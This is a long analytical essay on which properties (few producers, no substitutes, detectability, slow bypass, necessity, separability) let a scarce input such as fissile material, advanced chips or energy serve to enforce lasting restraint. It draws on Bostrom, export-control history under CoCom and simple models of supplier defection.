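# What makes a scarce input an effective chokepoint for enforcing restraint

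## What is a chokepoint, and why would anyone rest restraint on one?

A chokepoint is an input, or a stage in the supply of an input, that an activity cannot do without and that few actors control. The original chokepoints were straits and mountain passes. Writers on economics and security now also use the word for refined rare earths, dollar payments and advanced computer chips, because governments have learned to put pressure on one another by withholding them. A smaller literature is about using chokepoints to prevent a dangerous or irreversible activity altogether, since no world government exists to forbid it. The aim is restraint, which means not doing something one could do, either because many actors agree to forgo it or because someone forces them to. The holder is the state, firm or group that controls the chokepoint, and the restricted activity is the one this control is meant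 to prevent or limit.

Whether such restraint is possible can depend on a physical fact about inputs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of drawing useful energy from nuclear reactions. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks us to suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

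A government that grasped the danger could try secrecy, but it would have to close university physics departments without explaining why, and some of the dismissed researchers would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would also discover the method on their own. Bostrom thinks controlling supply is hardly more promising. Nobody could remove metal from a civilisation. A state could ban glass production and confiscate existing panes, but fragments would remain in the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries and magnets. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, even a partial ban would take paid informers, frequent raids on private homes and savage punishments, and many cities would still be lost.

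In the real world, when Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons and no non-state group was believed ever to have had one. He gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit. Those efforts had something to target, since inspectors can watch enrichment plants and reactors. They could not watch every window if a bomb could be made with ordinary glass. The real and imagined histories have the same states, rivalries and physicists, but differ in the materials needed to build a bomb.

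Bostrom generalises the lesson. He writes that restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure works well against some threats, but fails when the economy needs the ingredients in too many places or when they are already everywhere by the time somebody discovers the dangerous idea. Glass has both defects. In discussing surveillance, he also asks how long a destructive act takes to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour nobody wants to prohibit. The same questions apply to attempts to get round a control on supply.

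A physical barrier can also change. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, because any technique that makes weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller industrial footprint weakens a barrier that now exists without any policy. Policy can sometimes create a chokepoint deliberately. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine.

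Chokepoints appeal because the alternatives are weak or intrusive. One is to change what people want, but Bostrom expects little from it. Nobody knows how many people willing to cause destruction a future technology would need before it devastated civilisation, so he spreads his belief roughly evenly over several orders of magnitude. On that assumption, halving the number of such people lowers the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. (Halving moves a number by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 per cent of a six-order range and 10 per cent of a three-order range.) Another alternative is to watch everybody. Bostrom sketches a system in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies the footage in real time, and officers review what it flags. At about 140 dollars per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Watching a few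 dozen plants would be much easier than watching several billion people, and would leave citizens much more liberty.

### Why the long reflection needs restraint that lasts

Supply controls usually last a few years, during a war or a trade dispute. Some philosophers want humanity to hold back from certain acts for far longer. They propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what it should aim for. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects most of the early statements of the idea, including one from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The institute's version lasts perhaps tens of thousands of years and would postpone choices such as whether to attempt spreading to the stars.

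The case for waiting comes mainly from the philosopher William MacAskill, in interviews that MichaelA excerpts. People in the past were confident of moral views that now look abominable. Even Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics, defended slavery. People today probably make equally serious errors without noticing, and if humanity settles the galaxy before thinking these questions through, it may carry those errors everywhere. Waiting would sacrifice little by comparison. A civilisation that might last for billions of years could spend 10,000 of them on reflection, which MacAskill compares to a young person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The reference entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths ranging from "centuries (or more)", from the philosopher Toby Ord, to a million years, from MacAskill.

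Ord puts the long reflection second in a sequence of three phases. The first is reaching existential security, which he defines, as quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, as a place where the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". Keeping the risk low is the harder part, because if a ban on an irreversible act fails after forty years, the act can't be undone. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that the phases can happen in this order, since humanity may be unable to remove the great risks without making momentous and irreversible decisions along the way. If he is right, restraint has to begin before existential security is reached, among states that still distrust one another.

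The economist Robin Hanson (2021) rejected the proposal outright in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. In the excerpts quoted in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small local choices are correlated across people and time, and that within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, enough to deserve the name "world government". He expects that people who grew up under it would come to see a static world as proper. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change, and the regime might continue forever.

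This seems right as an objection to freezing society, but it has less force against forbidding a short list of acts. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, and proposals to control an input aim at that kind of limited restraint. Participants in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* discussed how far it could extend. One thought that nobody could suppress the extension of human life for millennia, because too many people would want it for themselves, but that delay was conceivable for technologies that cost a great deal to develop and offer no clear private benefit. Another would permit changes that are merely very hard to reverse and firmly forbid those that are irreversible even in principle, but someone replied that reversibility is itself a matter of cost. The line is therefore blurred, but an act that needs a great deal of something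 scarce is still a much better candidate for restraint than a drift in values or manners, which needs no input anyone could withhold.

The restraint also doesn't have to be set for centuries at the outset. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes that the country leading in AI start by pausing frontier development for one month. During that month it would discover that it needs another, and so on for as long as deliberation requires. A control that could never win a vote to last a thousand years might win repeated votes to extend it by one year. The essay also warns that leaders could entrench themselves in the same way. If the leaders of a one-world government could secure their power for only ten years, they might use that time to secure the next twenty, and the twenty to secure forty.

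That dark version is one reason people who take these risks seriously may still not want a world government. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, writes in an essay on slowing AI development that no international body does what national governments do at home. He is unsure that anyone should want one with a state-like monopoly on violence, even if it made AI much safer. He looks instead to treaties, inspectorates and export controls, and considers the very specific supply chain behind AI computing a significant source of leverage. Crawford takes the opposite view of world government in *Brightening the Skies*. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks expansion into space is an unacceptable risk, and Crawford replies that stronger planetary and interplanetary government, organized federally, could mitigate the danger. Controlling an input gives narrower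 power than a federal world government would have, though whoever controls something everybody needs is still powerful.

Carlsmith thinks that rivals who fear the same catastrophe could sometimes simply agree to hold back. He gives invented figures for a race between two countries to build superintelligent AI. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if you build it first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither of you rushes. You do better to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a better place in the surviving world may well not be worth that. Holding back can then be stable as long as each side expects it of the other. But Carlsmith points out that the arrangement breaks down if one party does not believe in the danger, because that party will rush whatever the others do and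 has no wish to sign anything. Withholding a necessary input restrains such a party without its agreement, provided that it cannot get the input elsewhere.

### Coercion and restraint

Most of what we know about chokepoints comes from attempts at coercion, so it matters how far that experience applies to restraint. Coercion succeeds when the holder of a chokepoint denies the target something and the target decides to change a policy to end the harm. Restraint succeeds only if no one, including the holder, carries out the restricted activity.

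*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) gives a clear recent example of coercion. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets. In April 2025 it answered American tariffs with strict controls on rare earth exports, and within weeks Ford had shut a factory for lack of magnets. The United States agreed to scale back the tariffs, and China suspended the controls. The coercion was a complete success for China, and it ended with rare earth exports resuming.

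About 20 per cent of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz. When Iran closed the strait at the start of the 2026 war, energy prices soared and, in Fishman's account, Washington had to shift its war aims. Had Iran wanted to stop the world from burning oil, the closure would have been nearly useless, because the other four-fifths of supply kept moving. Coercion can work despite a lot of leakage as long as it causes enough pain, but a single leak may end restraint for good if the act cannot be undone.

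Fishman distinguishes two further purposes, to stigmatise and to weaken. Stigmatising measures express disapproval and perhaps do little else. Weakening measures, among which he includes American controls on chip exports to China, deny an adversary technology, capital or markets with no expectation that it will change its mind. Weakening is closer to restraint, because its effect depends on what is denied rather than on how the target reacts. But the stated aim of the chip controls was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" for the United States, and a chokepoint holder that wants a lead intends to continue the activity itself.

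These purposes call for different uses of the same chokepoint. Fishman reasons that to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the United States should let China grow more dependent on American technology and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve, but to weaken China's forces beforehand, it should cut off the technology now. Restraint requires denying access from the start and continuing to deny it. Fishman also finds that every use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to reduce their dependence on it. Continuous denial therefore starts creating competing suppliers from the first day, whereas a threat that never has to be carried out may remain effective for decades.

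Bargaining also works differently under restraint than under coercion. A coercer wants to be able to lift the measure, because relief is what the target gets for giving way. A chokepoint holder enforcing restraint defeats its purpose if it trades access for some other concession. According to Fishman, Washington began to ease its restrictions on advanced AI chips in the later rounds of the rare-earth dispute. That may have been a sensible way to settle a trade war, but nobody could have relied on those restrictions to last for a generation.

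### The published lists

Several authors have listed what makes an input a good point of control. Their lists only partly overlap, and most of the differences make sense given what each author wanted the control for.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties of computing power that would help governments see, steer and police the development of AI. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in big buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever possesses the hardware can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in very few firms. The paper grades data, algorithms and talent on the same properties. Computing power rates high on all four, while data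 rates low on detectability and concentration of supply, algorithms low on detectability, and talent low on quantifiability. The grades are the judgement of people who favour governing AI through computing power, and no measured threshold defines "high" or "medium", but the ordering is hard to dispute.

Every control on supply presupposes excludability, the ability to keep others from using the input. A chip has an owner who can unplug it, and while one user occupies it, another cannot use the same capacity. A published algorithm has neither feature, since anyone can copy it easily and the original owner still has it, so a guard would notice nothing missing. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Szilard's secret in the easy-nukes story would be just as hard to contain. Once knowledge is out,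 no one can withhold it, so it cannot serve as a chokepoint.

Fishman, who writes for American officials who want to win economic conflicts, says a true chokepoint meets three conditions. A single country or close coalition must have a dominant share of the market, typically near 90 per cent. There must be no substitutes in the short term. And the holder must inflict much more pain than it suffers. Medical masks failed the second condition. The United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, and the shortage was severe, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. American tariffs on Canada fail the third. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly send them elsewhere, but a 25 per cent tariff would also raise American fuel and power prices and disrupt car-making. Washington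 soon exempted most of the trade.

The third list comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Its *Economic Warfare and Military Power* examines how to make it harder for a rival to turn money and materials into weapons, and proposes three principles. Fungibility concerns whether the rival can replace the input, and elasticity concerns how quickly and cheaply the rival can adjust. Market making means building allied markets so deep and useful that staying in them and complying is easier than leaving. All three depend on verification, the ability to prove who made a thing and whose hands it passed through.

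| Property | Sastry and colleagues | Fishman | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of control | Governing an activity | Mainly coercion | Weakening a rival |
| Few producers | Concentrated supply | Dominant share | A central place in deep markets |
| No substitutes | Touched on under supply | None in the short term | Low fungibility |
| Visibility | Detectability and quantifiability | Absent | Verification |
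| Time to adjust | Touched on under supply | Only as "the short term" | Elasticity |
| Power to exclude | Excludability | Presupposed | Presupposed |
| Pain | Absent | Asymmetric pain | A rising premium for the rival |

All three lists require that the holder occupy a commanding position in supply and that the input be hard to replace. Their other conditions differ. Fishman has no condition about visibility, and coercion hardly needs one, because if the target feels enough pain to concede, undetected smuggling has made no difference to the result. Sastry and colleagues require the input to be both visible and measurable, because a regulator has to find violations and say where the legal limit lies. CSIS requires verification because Russia, after 2022, obtained sanctioned semiconductors through Central Asian intermediaries in small transactions that moved faster than anyone audited them.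 According to CSIS, whether the adversary finds a substitute, which it often can, matters less in practice than whether anyone notices before the goods have become weapons.

Pain is central to Fishman's list and absent from the list by Sastry and colleagues. Coercion works by causing pain. In restraint, pain is a harmful side effect, because the more the denial hurts, the more the excluded parties will spend to get around it. The holder's own losses matter for a different reason. A holder under restraint gives up the benefits of the restricted activity along with everyone else, and these losses continue year after year, with no surrender to end them.

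Part of market making is useful for restraint as well as for trade wars. If permitted users can buy what they need easily and cheaply from the existing suppliers, few of them have a reason to finance a rival supply chain. The remaining customers for such a chain are those who want the restricted activity. CSIS adds that large purchases in a thin market move prices and leave a visible trail, so pushing those customers out of the deep market also makes them easier to find. The measure of success is different, however. CSIS would be satisfied if the adversary paid an escalating premium for each unit of military capability, but for restraint, a premium only delays the restricted activity unless it is too high for anyone to pay.

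Time gets the least attention in the three lists. Sastry and colleagues observe that entry barriers are high and that the most advanced machines for printing chips took decades to develop. Fishman requires only that substitutes be missing in the short term. That is long enough to win a dispute, but if a control is meant to last for generations, people will have generations to build a way around it.

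### Four criteria and two preconditions

An input used to enforce restraint should therefore meet four criteria. It should have few enough producers that they can act together. It should have no substitute in the restricted activity. Others should be able to detect a bypass in time to stop it (a bypass is any way of carrying out the activity despite the control, whether through diversion, secret production, a substitute or a rival supply chain). Finally, a determined actor should need a long time to build a way around the control. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, if a bypass would take twenty years to build, inspectors have more time to detect it.

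Even an input that fully met all four criteria would achieve little unless it also met two preconditions. The first is necessity, which means that the restricted activity cannot be done without a substantial amount of the input. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists nearly the same properties of computing power as Sastry and colleagues, but puts "Compute is necessary" first, whereas the earlier paper argued separately for the importance of computing power. Vanilla, for example, fails this condition for baking cakes. Most bakers like to have it, but if someone bought every pod in the world and there were no artificial flavouring, people would still bake plain cakes. The amount needed must be substantial because an activity that needs only a little of an input can continue using old stocks and petty theft.

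Separability means that the restricted use of an input can be stopped while its permitted uses continue. A landlord who cuts the electricity to a whole apartment building to silence one tenant's stereo also turns off every refrigerator, and the neighbours will have the power back on by evening. Neither of the more technical lists includes separability among its principles, though both sources describe the problem. Sastry and colleagues note that most data centres run AI alongside other work, and CSIS notes that governments cannot always tell military activity from civilian commerce. A society may accept the loss of permitted uses during a short emergency, but it almost certainly will not accept it for decades. When an input is not separable, the restriction therefore tends to fail in a way that looks like a lack of political will.

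Glass in the easy-nukes world meets the necessity condition by Bostrom's stipulation, but it fails on separability and on the number of producers, which is enough to make controls on it ineffective. Real inputs give less clear-cut results, and four of them make useful tests.

Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs, has the longest record of deliberate control. Developers use leading-edge chips, the processors made with the most advanced manufacturing, to train and run the largest AI systems. Rocket launch is currently the only way off the planet, so the act that advocates of the long reflection most want to postpone depends on it. Energy is the broadest of the four because every activity needs it, which also makes it the hardest to withhold from one use alone.

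## How few producers are few enough?

An excluded buyer needs only one willing seller, so every producer of the input has to take part in the control. This is easier to arrange when there are few producers. Three producers form three pairs that have to trust each other, while ten form 45. With few producers, inspectors also have fewer factories and ports to watch.

A supplier in a small group can also see the effect of its own choice. If there are only two suppliers and one refuses to sell, it knows the buyer may have to go without. One supplier among forty can reasonably suppose that another will make the sale, in which case refusing loses it an order without protecting anyone.

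### Measuring concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. For three suppliers with shares of 85, 10 and 5 per cent, it is 7,225 + 100 + 25 = 7,350. A single supplier would give the maximum of 10,000, and ten equal suppliers would give 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.4 in the three-supplier example.

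So the example is close to a monopoly. That is a fair description when the aim is to raise prices or put pressure on another country, but it is misleading when the aim is restraint. Squaring the shares gives small suppliers very little weight, so the smallest supplier, with 5 per cent of output, contributes only 25 points, a third of 1 per cent of the total. Suppose the restricted activity needs 2 per cent of world output. The smallest supplier could then provide all of it twice over, so the control fails unless all three suppliers take part. It is more useful to count the suppliers that could each provide enough for the restricted activity on their own, which in this example is three.

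The index also leaves out countries that could make the input but do not. Many countries import things they could produce themselves because importing is cheaper. Continuous denial of the input encourages new suppliers, so a list of today's producers can soon be too short.

The result also depends on whether one counts firms or governments. According to *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, chip-design software comes from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics. With equal shares, they would have an index of about 3,333. But all three are American in origin, and if the US government can order all of them to stop selling, an index of governments would be 10,000. (Germany's Siemens now owns Mentor, so the German government might claim a say too.) The number of governments matters most for reaching an agreement, but the number of firms still matters for enforcing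 it, because every firm has employees who might make an illegal sale.

### The narrowest stage

Most inputs pass through several stages of production, and the number of suppliers can differ greatly from one stage to the next. China mines about 60 per cent of the world's rare earth ore but refines about 90 per cent of rare earths, according to *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces about 70 per cent of cobalt ore, while China refines about 80 per cent of the metal. Counting only mines, or only the factories that make batteries and magnets, would miss China's large share of refining. The stage with the fewest suppliers, if all supply must pass through it, determines how many parties have to agree.

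American officials came to a related view during the Cold War. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* describes how a 1976 report to the Pentagon, known as the Bucy report, recommended controlling manufacturing know-how and "keystone equipment" (the sophisticated machines a country needs to make other things) instead of end products. Fewer firms can build an advanced machine tool than can build what it produces, so there are fewer suppliers to control. But a leak at this stage does more damage than the leak of an end product, because a smuggled milling machine can go on making submarine propellers for years.

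### How long can a group of suppliers hold?

In a simple model, the probability that a control lasts falls exponentially as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose each supplier has a 0.99 probability of keeping to the control each year, independently of the others, and a single defection breaks it. The probability that all *n* suppliers comply for *T* years is then 0.99 raised to the power *n* × *T*.

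| Suppliers | All hold for 10 years | All hold for 50 years | All hold for 200 years | Even chance of a defection within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 61% | 13% | 69 years |
| 3 | 74% | 22% | 0.2% | 23 years |
| 10 | 37% | 0.7% | Practically nil | 7 years |

The figure of 0.99 is invented, but it is hardly pessimistic, since it means a supplier would keep its promise for a century on average. Ten suppliers would each have to be 99.9 per cent reliable to have the same chance of all lasting 50 years as one supplier at 99 per cent. Even that one supplier would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting the thousand years that some advocates of the long reflection have in mind.

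The least realistic assumption is that suppliers defect independently. If the whole 1 per cent risk came instead from events that affect all suppliers together, such as a general loss of belief in the danger, ten suppliers would have the same 61 per cent chance as one of lasting 50 years, but any failure would happen everywhere at once. Suppliers may also defect only because another has already done so. In that case the first breach comes no sooner than in the table, but it is much harder to repair.

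The model also assumes that no defector ever returns. If defectors instead came back after two years on average, each supplier would comply about 98 per cent of the time, and all ten would comply at once about 82 per cent of the time, far better than the figures in the table. A two-year lapse in compliance may do little harm if the restricted activity needs ten years of steady supply, but if one shipment is enough, the defector's return comes too late.

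A second supplier can strengthen the restraint if the buyer needs something from both. Suppose production has two stages, each with a single supplier, so the buyer gets nothing unless both defect. Under the same assumptions, each has a 39.5 per cent chance of defecting within 50 years, so the chance that both do is about 16 per cent and the chance that at least one holds is about 84 per cent. The protection is weaker if the later supplier already has what it needs from the earlier one. For example, TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced chips, already has machines from ASML, the only company that makes them.

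On these figures, a control that has to last for generations needs either something close to a single supplier, which brings a risk of abuse, or a group whose members have very strong reasons to stay loyal.

### What a defector can earn

The more suppliers refuse to sell to an excluded buyer, the more each remaining supplier can gain by selling. Suppose a machine costs $1 million to build and is worth $10 million to the excluded buyer. If ten suppliers are willing to sell it, competition keeps the price near $1 million. If nine of them refuse, the tenth can ask for almost $10 million. A second seller would bring the price down again, so a supplier profits most by selling while all the others still refuse.

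Cartels have the same difficulty, since each member can gain by secretly selling more than its quota. But loyal members get a high price for what they do sell. Suppliers who enforce restraint earn nothing from the sales they refuse, so they need some other reason to keep refusing.

A penalty can deter defection, but it has to be large. If a defector stands to gain 9 million dollars and has a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 36 million dollars for the sale to lose money on average. There is little direct evidence of what defectors have charged. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the report of an American panel with access to classified intelligence, says only that illegal re-export to embargoed countries could be "highly lucrative". It lists this among several reasons the trade continued, along with weak penalties and governments that did not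 feel threatened by the Soviet Union.

### The Western embargo

Outside the nuclear field, where exporters have their own agreements, the main evidence on how suppliers act as a group comes from CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994, its members tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. By 1990 it had 17 members, made up of Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

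CoCom never had a treaty. It worked by consensus, which according to the National Academies required only that no member dissent. The rule covered which goods to control, which countries to embargo, and whether to allow a particular sale of embargoed goods. A single member could therefore block an exception or stop the group from controlling something new. Each government then enforced the decisions through its own licensing system, with varying levels of funding and commitment.

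Countries joined the group partly under American pressure. Under the Battle Act, passed soon after the Korean War began, the United States could cut off economic aid to any country that would not help control strategic exports. Wallerstein and Snyder add that the American economy was strong enough at the time to bear the cost of leading the embargo, and that Western Europe was too busy recovering to think much about trade with the East, though neither condition lasted.

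Lind and Mastanduno (2025) review CoCom's record in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*) and consider CoCom an unusually favourable case. The technology was concentrated among the United States and its closest allies, which faced a common enemy and did at most 10 per cent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. A group of more than a dozen governments is unlikely to have much better conditions.

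One of Lind and Mastanduno's main findings is that the controls kept expanding, in the sense that they affected more of the economy. The number of entries on the list fell in the late 1950s and then seems to have changed little for thirty years, though the sources may not count quite the same units. Time's *Cutting the List* reported the initial reduction, from 181 embargoed items to 118. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a review soon afterwards gives 120, and Tech Monitor reported 116 categories just before another round of cuts in 1990.

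American officials had several reasons to keep export controls broad. Civilian industry supports military power, so whenever fear of the Soviet Union rose, they wanted to control more civilian technology. In the late 1970s the Pentagon listed fifteen broad areas of critical technology, including software and computer networking, and Washington pressed its partners to follow. Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour that had nothing to do with technology. Members of Congress publicised embarrassing cases, such as the Soviet army using trucks in Afghanistan that came from a factory with Western equipment. Officials learned that it was safer to keep an item under control than to release it.

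Controlling more kinds of goods means controlling more suppliers. In the 1980s, very few companies could make the best machine tools, but a great many could make a personal computer. The National Academies found that before CoCom lifted its controls on most personal computers in 1990, the Soviet Union could already legally buy machines made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, neither of which belonged to CoCom.

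CoCom had tried since 1984 to bring such countries in, with limited success. Washington threatened to withhold technology from those that refused, but according to the National Academies the threat was hollow, because American companies needed the markets and the countries could buy elsewhere. In 1989 the United States approved 4,960 export licences for Taiwan, which had signed no agreement, and rejected only 12. South Korea, which had signed one, got 4,017 approvals and no rejections, so it gained very little by cooperating. The National Academies panel advised CoCom to control only goods produced exclusively by its members or by fully cooperating outsiders. In effect, what went on the list would depend on the number of suppliers. CoCom's own history gives this some support, since Lind and Mastanduno think it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow embargo.

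### Where suppliers broke ranks

During the 1970s relations with Moscow improved, and members, including the United States, began requesting thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its partners did too. Their defections were correlated because the same change in political climate weakened everyone's commitment. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members returned to restraint and agreed to propose no more exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted, but the Soviets still had the machines they had bought.

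The worst quarrel was over goods that CoCom had not agreed to control. When Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration restricted exports of oil and gas equipment for a pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe, and applied the restrictions to European companies that used American parts. European governments told their companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts. Wallerstein and Snyder recount that Britain and France passed laws forbidding companies on their territory to comply. For years afterwards, CoCom's other leading members suspected that American proposals served American foreign policy more than the common embargo.

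The most famous breach came in late 1983 and early 1984, when the Soviet Union acquired several advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the electronic controls. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in violation of the rules. The French government defended those sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well".

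Both kinds of failure in the durability model occurred here. The French sales made Toshiba's refusal look pointless, so one defection led to another. The need for suppliers in two countries should have been a safeguard, but it failed because Toshiba and Kongsberg were partners in the deal. In 1988 Congress passed a law that shut companies convicted of such sales out of the American market for two to five years. For a large exporter, that could easily cost more than the sale was worth, but the threat works only on firms that want to sell to Americans.

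### Did CoCom hold the Soviet Union back?

The Soviet Union never caught up with the West in advanced technology, but Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the main cause was the Soviet economy rather than the embargo. They argue that the Soviets stole, smuggled or bought much of what they needed. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. The National Academies cite a Soviet estimate that about 70 per cent of the items acquired in the West were under export control.

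Using Western technology was harder than obtaining it. Soviet managers were rewarded for meeting production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar machine put the quota at risk. When engineers copied a Western factory, Western technology had advanced by the time the copy was running. At one chemical plant, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them unused, while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, reports that studies designed to measure the effect of the controls found no substantial evidence that it was significant.

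Other evidence suggests that CoCom did delay the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno themselves cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded from a study of Soviet technology imports that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it slowed progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. If that is right, tighter controls would have preserved more of the lead. AFSA adds that the Soviet government lobbied hard against the controls, which would have been strange if the controls did no harm.

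None of this is decisive. The Pentagon ran the controls and had an interest in showing that leaks were damaging. The National Academies, drawing on Defense Department and intelligence estimates, reported that Soviet acquisitions had not reduced the Western lead. The United States was ahead in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, compared with 13 in 1986, though the two lists of technologies differed slightly. The Soviet Union was still at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key areas.

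The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a country that is bad at copying machines depends more on buying them. Even a leaky embargo can delay such a country, whereas a country better at copying might need only a few samples. Most plausibly, CoCom caused some years of delay, against an opponent that was unusually poor at using what it obtained. That delay was useful to NATO, which relied on better weapons to offset larger Soviet forces and so needed only to stay ahead. It would not have been enough for restraint, because a country that is always behind can still do what its rival did five years earlier.

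## When can an input be replaced?

Even if every supplier refuses to sell, a buyer may manage without the input. During the Second World War, Germany lost its main foreign suppliers of oil and kept petrol mainly for the armed forces. Civilians fitted their vehicles with a simple device that turned wood into gas for the engine. Wood takes up much more room than petrol, but it let people keep driving. According to *Supplement to “What If?”* (2022), a set of historical cases that accompanied a forecast about Russian gas, up to 500,000 civilian vehicles were running on wood by the end of the war.

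### Four kinds of replacement

An input can be replaced when another material does the same job, as wood gas did. In 2010 China, then almost the only supplier of rare earths, in effect stopped exporting them to Japan. Japanese headphone makers, which had used rare earths because they were cheap, switched completely to other materials. A holder can sometimes respond by controlling the substitute as well, which is one way that lists of controlled goods grow, but this would not have been possible with the firewood used to make wood gas.

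Sometimes a different process produces the same material, as with the laser method of enriching uranium that worries Bostrom. A new process weakens controls on equipment or raw materials the most, because the excluded buyer no longer needs either.

People can also reach the same end without the input or anything like it. When car makers ran short of microchips after 2020, Peugeot replaced digital speedometers with analogue ones, which still showed drivers their speed. The harm that a control is meant to prevent is often broader than the activity it names, so blocking that activity may not prevent the harm. A state that wants to be able to threaten foreign cities might turn to biological weapons if it cannot get plutonium.

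Finally, a buyer can use less of the input per unit of result. Japanese glassmakers began to recycle the cerium powder they used for polishing, and Ford sold cars without the rear-seat controls for the air conditioning. This is the hardest kind of replacement for a holder to counter, because the buyer doesn't have to purchase anything new that a supplier could refuse. It can also undo a cut completely. If a control removes 90 per cent of the supply, the buyer is back where it started once it needs only a tenth as much per unit, which takes a little over three halvings. With one halving every ten years, the control would last 33 years, but with one every year it would last little more than three. (The computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has been falling, which makes this a serious matter for controls on chips.)

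In practice, people combine these methods. In August 1943, American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, a small town that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Bearing output fell by more than a third, but the machines had survived better than the buildings, so the Germans moved production to other regions. They also drew on stocks, imported bearings from Sweden and redesigned weapons to take other types. Reports at the time found no effect on essential war production. No single measure had to make up the whole loss, so an input may be replaceable even if each alternative is too small on its own.

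### What a stockpile does

A stockpile delays the need to replace an input, and how long it lasts depends on the size of the shortfall. German gas stores can hold about 246 terawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of what the country used to burn in a year. Full stores could cover a shortfall of 20 per cent of that former use for about 15 months, but a shortfall of 90 per cent for only a little over three.

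A holder that plans a cutoff may therefore try to run down the stocks first. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes how Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, controlled Germany's largest gas storage site and kept it almost empty during 2021, which few people outside the industry noticed.

When an activity needs more of the input every year, a stockpile only delays the effect of a control. However, some restricted activities need a fixed quantity of the input once. If an actor already has that much when the control begins, refusing to sell it more will not prevent the activity.

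### The elasticity of substitution

Economists summarise how easily other inputs replace a scarce one with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent rise in the price of an input relative to the others leads producers to use about 2 per cent less of it relative to the others. If it is zero, they follow a fixed recipe, and having more of the other ingredients doesn't help. (The elasticity that CSIS discusses is a price elasticity, which measures how far demand responds to price. For an input with a small share of costs, the two numbers are nearly the same.)

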